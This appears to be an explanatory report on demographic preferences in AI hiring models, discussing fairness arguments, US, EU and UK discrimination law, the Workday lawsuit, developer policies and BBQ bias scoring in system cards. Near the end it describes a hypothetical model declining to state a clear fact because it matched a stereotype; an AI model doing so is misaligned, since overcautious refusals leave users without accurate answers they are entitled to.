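Human bias varies from one recruiter to the next, which gives applicants some chance of avoiding it. For example, a borderline candidate who applied to ten companies, with an independent 20% chance of an interview at each, would have an 89% chance of getting at least one. If all ten companies used the same model and it gave the same result every time, the chance would be only 20%.

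Tamkin and colleagues point to earlier work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on this problem, known as outcome homogenisation. A quirk that does little harm at one company can shut people out when many companies share the system. Real employers use different models and instructions, so their decisions will vary more than in the example. But Wang and colleagues found similar preferences in models from every developer they tested, and warn that the labour market as a whole could reproduce them. A man who narrowly misses out on a job because of a model's preference may face the same preference at the next company.

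Widespread use of models that favour women weakens Warren's argument that gains and losses even out over a lifetime. The argument relies on men benefiting from sexism elsewhere, which becomes less likely as more employers use these models. For race, widespread use might instead strengthen the case for correction if the companies that discriminate most adopted the models. It also makes mistakes easier to fix, since a developer can change one model more easily than a regulator can change how thousands of recruiters behave.

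### Who has the authority to set the preference?

Even someone who supports correction may doubt that an AI company should decide on it. Justice Powell accepted that a state may try to remedy past discrimination, but thought the medical school was in no position to determine who had suffered it and what they were owed. Its job was education, and no legislature had asked it to make such findings. A software company has even less claim to make that decision for every employer that uses its product.

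Some researchers at AI companies agree. Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, write that developers should not just build in their own moral beliefs, and that a society with different values needs a fair process for choosing an AI's principles. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic declined to say how far developers should correct a preference for disadvantaged groups. They presented their anti-discrimination prompts as a "dial" that companies, governments and others could use to control that preference. They also argued that governments and society should influence whether models make high-stakes decisions at all.

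A developer cannot avoid the question by doing nothing, because every model treats groups in some way, and equal treatment is itself one of the disputed positions. People also disagree about how far principles of justice apply to private companies. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some readers of Rawls limit these principles to institutions with legal power to coerce, while others consider how profound an institution's effects are. The second group has more reason to include a developer as more employers rely on its model.

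### Chosen corrections and accidental ones

Two hospitals could both hire Black nurses at 1.09 times the rate of equally qualified white nurses, but for different reasons. The first refused to hire Black nurses for decades and now has a published policy of preferring them, with a stated reason and a review date. The second has no such history and bought screening software that happens to favour Black applicants. Only the first hospital can defend its preference as a deliberate remedy for its own past discrimination.

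The compensatory argument supports the first hospital, which is compensating for a wrong of its own. It can set the preference according to that wrong, and a rejected applicant can challenge its reasons. The second hospital may owe these applicants nothing, and its software would apply the same preference for any employer. Thomson's argument could apply to it only if society as a whole owes compensation and someone with authority has decided that hospitals should help provide it.

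Arguments based on results apply to both hospitals. If a preference helps people who are badly off or reduces a group's subordination, a prioritarian or a follower of Fiss has a reason to welcome it, whether or not anyone intended it. But the second hospital needs evidence that its software has this effect, because the preference might mainly help well-off applicants, or the software might also penalise disabled nurses.

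Cohen would object to both policies, since a white nurse who loses out because of race has the same complaint in each case. The second policy is also undisclosed, so the nurse cannot contest it, and an employer that already has its own policy may unknowingly apply the preference twice. If the employer's policy favours Black applicants by a factor of 1.2 and the software multiplies that by 1.09, the combined factor is about 1.31.

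An accidental preference may not be anyone's fault at first. Claude 2's preferences, for instance, may have been an unintended side effect of its training. Parfit describes a view on which inequality is unjust only if it involves wrongdoing, so nothing is unjust if nobody could have changed it. But once an audit has found such a preference and the developer can reduce it, leaving it in place is a decision that needs a justification.

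The arguments about authority and disclosure support making models neutral by default and leaving any correction to institutions that can explain it and answer for it. This would fit Thomson's argument and address Powell's doubts, but Cohen would reject the institutions' correction too. It also has a drawback for anyone who cares mainly about results. If most employers never added a correction and human recruiters still made the later decisions, Black applicants would lose the small offset that the model's preference now gives them.

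## What the law and developers' own rules ask for

Discrimination law limits employers' freedom to decide whether a screening model should correct for inequality. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars an employer from refusing to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (quoted in Thinkport's *Excerpts from the Civil Rights Act of 1964*). The ban protects white applicants and men as well as the groups that faced most of the discrimination in 1964.

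Job applicants can bring two kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant argues that the employer treated them worse because of their group. In a disparate impact claim, they argue that a seemingly neutral rule, such as a strength test, excludes far more of one group than another. The employer can answer an impact claim by showing that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business.

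If a model favours women, a rejected man might bring a claim arguing either that he would have got an interview if he had been a woman, or that the model passes far fewer men than women.

### A small preference under the four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has a rule of thumb for disparate impact. Officials generally see evidence of it when a race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 1978). The comparison is with whichever group has the highest rate, so the rule can protect white applicants and men too.

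Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names in the audit by Gao and colleagues. It would have interviewed about 43.5% of candidates with Black names and 40.5% of those with white names:

40.5 / 43.5 = 0.93

This is well above 0.8, so the model passes. But in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%, it offered the same résumé an interview under one name and not the other. Given the 3.01-point gap, it must have accepted only the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and only the white name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, so the surplus of about 720 pairs favouring the Black name is better evidence of a racial preference than the full 3,643.

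The same calculation for other preferences gives mostly similar results:

| Model or process | Favoured group | Other group's rate as a share of the favoured group's | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues | Black names | 0.93 | Passes |
| Average assistant, Wang and colleagues | Black candidates | 0.92 | Passes |
| Average assistant, Wang and colleagues | Women | 0.89 | Passes |
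| Claude 3 Haiku, Gao and colleagues | Women | 0.79 | Narrowly fails |
| Three stages, each like the average assistant | Women | About 0.7 | Fails |

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that an employer is safe, because under the guidelines a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the gap between 43.5% and 40.5% is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 from each group, it is 4.3 standard errors. A large employer could therefore fail the statistical part with the same model that a small employer could use for years without anyone noticing the gap.

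Officials following the guidelines usually do not examine each stage of a selection process if the final selection rates are balanced. They could therefore miss a model's preference for women if human interviewers' preference for men offsets it. However, the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not defeat a claim by applicants whom one stage unfairly screened out.

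The guidelines leave out age and disability, which other statutes cover. Assistants on average penalise disabled candidates, so an employer who checked only the four-fifths rule would miss one of the clearest remaining biases against a disadvantaged group. The rule's ratio also comes from real applicants, who differ in qualifications, so an employer cannot simply substitute the ratio from a paired audit.

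### Majority-group applicants and the problem of intent

Until 2025, some American courts required extra evidence from members of majority groups who brought disparate treatment cases. These plaintiffs had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court rejected this rule 9–0 on June 5, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. The plaintiff, Marlean Ames, is a straight woman who said her employer had favoured gay colleagues. The Court did not decide whether she was right and sent the case back to the lower courts.

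Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025) lists five federal circuits that had required stronger evidence from majority-group plaintiffs, and says more of these plaintiffs' claims may now survive early dismissal there. A white man rejected by a hiring model now needs the same kind of evidence as any other plaintiff. That evidence may be hard to get, because he cannot rerun the employer's software under a different name.

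A rejected male applicant who claims disparate treatment must normally also show intent, and the employer may not know that its software favours women. But if changing his sex would change the answer, he has lost an interview because of sex. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against a battery maker that kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead, holding that a policy that openly distinguishes by sex is disparate treatment even without ill will. That company had knowingly chosen its policy, so the case does not settle what happens when nobody chose the preference. An employer's excuse is much weaker if it keeps using the model after an audit has shown it the preference.

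Some ways of correcting a model's bias carry legal risks. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. If a court treated a model's rating as a test score, an employer could not legally offset the model's preference for Black applicants by adding points for white ones. Hiding names or switching to a less biased model would avoid this risk.

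The employer also cannot easily defend the preference as affirmative action. In cases from 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans that were deliberately adopted to address a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs and did not unnecessarily harm other workers. According to the 1978 guidelines, employers should also base selection under such plans on people's ability to do the work.

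### The Workday case

The most important American lawsuit about hiring software concerns bias against disadvantaged groups. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and being rejected each time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this. The judge has allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

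Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, however, general-purpose language models favoured candidates with a link to Morehouse. Workday's tools are different systems, so these results cannot be applied to them directly, and plaintiffs need evidence about the particular tool that screened them.

That evidence is now the main dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings Workday made on November 10, 2026. In one, it opposes letting the plaintiffs sue on behalf of what it says could be millions of applicants. It argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. In the other, it asks the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have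 joined the age discrimination claim, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them.

Workday also argues that employers, not their software vendor, decide whom to reject, but that argument has not ended the case. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. A hearing on both November filings is set for March 9, 2027. If the plaintiffs succeed, a vendor whose model favoured women could face the same kind of claim from men.

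### Federal policy since 2025

The Trump administration wants the government to stop using disparate impact. Its April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority in enforcement. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had explained how impact analysis applies to AI selection tools. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

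Neither step repeals Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. The law firm Littler notes that both kinds of claim remain available under federal and state law. Private plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims even if the government does not.

The agency has also rescinded its guidance on affirmative action. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said this reaffirmed that Title VII's "protections apply equally to all American workers", according to HR Dive (2026). Federal officials are now less likely to pursue an employer whose neutral-looking model passes too few Black applicants, and more likely to pursue one whose model openly favours them.

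A separate order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and lists things to avoid, including discrimination by race or sex and the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and ask vendors for documentation. The order does not cover purchases by private employers, but a company that sells one model to everyone has a reason to meet its terms.

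In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed going further, seeking comments on a policy under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives". Arnold & Porter (2026) trace the proposal to a December 2025 order about state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), complying with a state law would not excuse a company, but the company might avoid liability by being honest about its model's aims.

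According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the worry behind this is that a company might suppress a correct result to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. That worry makes more sense for factual questions than for a choice between two identical résumés, where neither answer is correct and so removing a group preference suppresses nothing true. The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the proposal withdrawn. It argues that the government would violate the First Amendment by judging which viewpoints are accurate, and that the agency has no power to override state AI laws.

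### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 law, which the proposal singles out, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. But its definition of discrimination excluded using AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

That duty never took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement law without it on May 14, 2026. From January 1, 2027, companies that use automated systems for decisions such as hiring must instead meet transparency and record-keeping requirements. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

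xAI's April 2026 lawsuit over the earlier version could delay even this narrower law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended for now. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on egregious and intentional violations. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding. Even so, an accidental preference of a few percentage points would seem to be a low priority.

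### European and British law

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell candidates that they are using the system and assign someone to oversee it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

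Developers need to know which groups people belong to in order to check a system for bias, but European data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Data on sex does not have this special protection, so a developer can test for a preference for women without relying on the exception.

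The Act does not define how much correction is acceptable, which is a matter for discrimination law. The EU's Court of Justice has set fairly precise limits in cases about women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer also had to consider reasons specific to the male candidate. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified woman.

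A model with a general preference for women would probably fail these tests, because it applies the preference whether or not women are under-represented and nothing ensures that it takes account of the man's individual circumstances. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the preference could outweigh several months of education, so it looks more like the Swedish rule than a tie-breaker.

British law has a similar tie-breaker. Under section 159 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group over one who is equally qualified, if this is a proportionate response. But the employer must not have a policy of treating the group more favourably. A model that favours the same group in every comparison acts much like an employer with such a policy, even though nobody wrote one.

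Lack of intent is a weaker defence in Britain than in the United States. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free, which then meant women from 60 and men from 65. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that the policy was direct sex discrimination because the man would have swum free if he had been a woman. A court could apply the same reasoning to an employer whose model holds men to a different standard.

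Disability is an exception to this symmetry, because British law lets employers treat disabled people more favourably and a non-disabled applicant cannot sue over it. The assistants' average preferences therefore fit the law poorly, since they favour women, for whom the law permits only limited preferences, and penalise disabled people, for whom it permits much more.

### What developers tell their models to do

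OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, comes closest to a rule of equal treatment. Under its 2025 editions, the assistant should handle similar cases consistently, including when only the demographic details of a request change, and should acknowledge and address potential biases where appropriate. This seems to require treating two equal résumés the same, but a reader who thinks an applicant's obstacles make the cases different could cite the same passage to support treating them differently.

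Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to explain how Claude should think and act, relies more on judgement. It lists fairness and equality, along with the safety of vulnerable groups, among many values for Claude to weigh when a request could cause harm, and gives neither general priority over the other. It tells Claude not to take part in illegal discrimination against users, even if the business deploying it wants that. However, a job applicant is usually not the user, because the employer gives the model its instructions.

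Google's AI principles commit the company to avoiding unfair bias but don't specify whether that means treating groups equally or correcting for disadvantage. Such wording could become more important if the FTC adopts its proposal. A company that promises consistency but knowingly sells a model that favours one group would find it harder to argue that it had been honest about the model's aims. The proposal applies less clearly to accidental preferences, because it is about companies that steer their models on purpose.

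### How system cards score bias

Developers also publish system cards, which report test results for a new model. Many of these cards include results from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), whose questions Paraschou and colleagues used to train their models. Half of BBQ's questions are called ambiguous, and the right reply to them is that the model cannot tell. In the other half, the text makes the answer clear, and that answer fits a stereotype about half the time.

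For the clear questions, the bias score uses only the answers that name someone:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name someone) − 1

The score is zero if half of these answers fit the stereotype, and +1 if all of them do. For ambiguous questions, researchers multiply the result by the share of questions the model got wrong, so a model that rarely guesses scores near zero. System cards usually give these scores as percentages.

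A negative score means that the answers went against stereotypes more often than they followed them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 clear questions, and the right answer fits the stereotype in 500 of them. The model replies that it cannot tell in 50 of those 500 and gets the other 950 questions right. Its score is 2 × (450/950) − 1, or about −5%. This is a real overcorrection, because the model refused to state a fact from the text when the fact matched a stereotype.

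On ambiguous questions, a model can score close to zero even when its guesses lean strongly in one direction. If it correctly declines to answer 980 of 1,000 questions, and 15 of its 20 guesses go against the stereotype, its score is only −1%. However, 20 guesses are too few to conclude much about the model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) gives signed scores for both kinds of question, all within about a point of zero. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reports accuracy instead. Accuracy counts mistakes in either direction the same way, so it cannot show an overcorrection.

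Even a signed score of zero would be weak evidence about hiring, because a model that has to pick one of two equal candidates can't reply that it is unable to tell.
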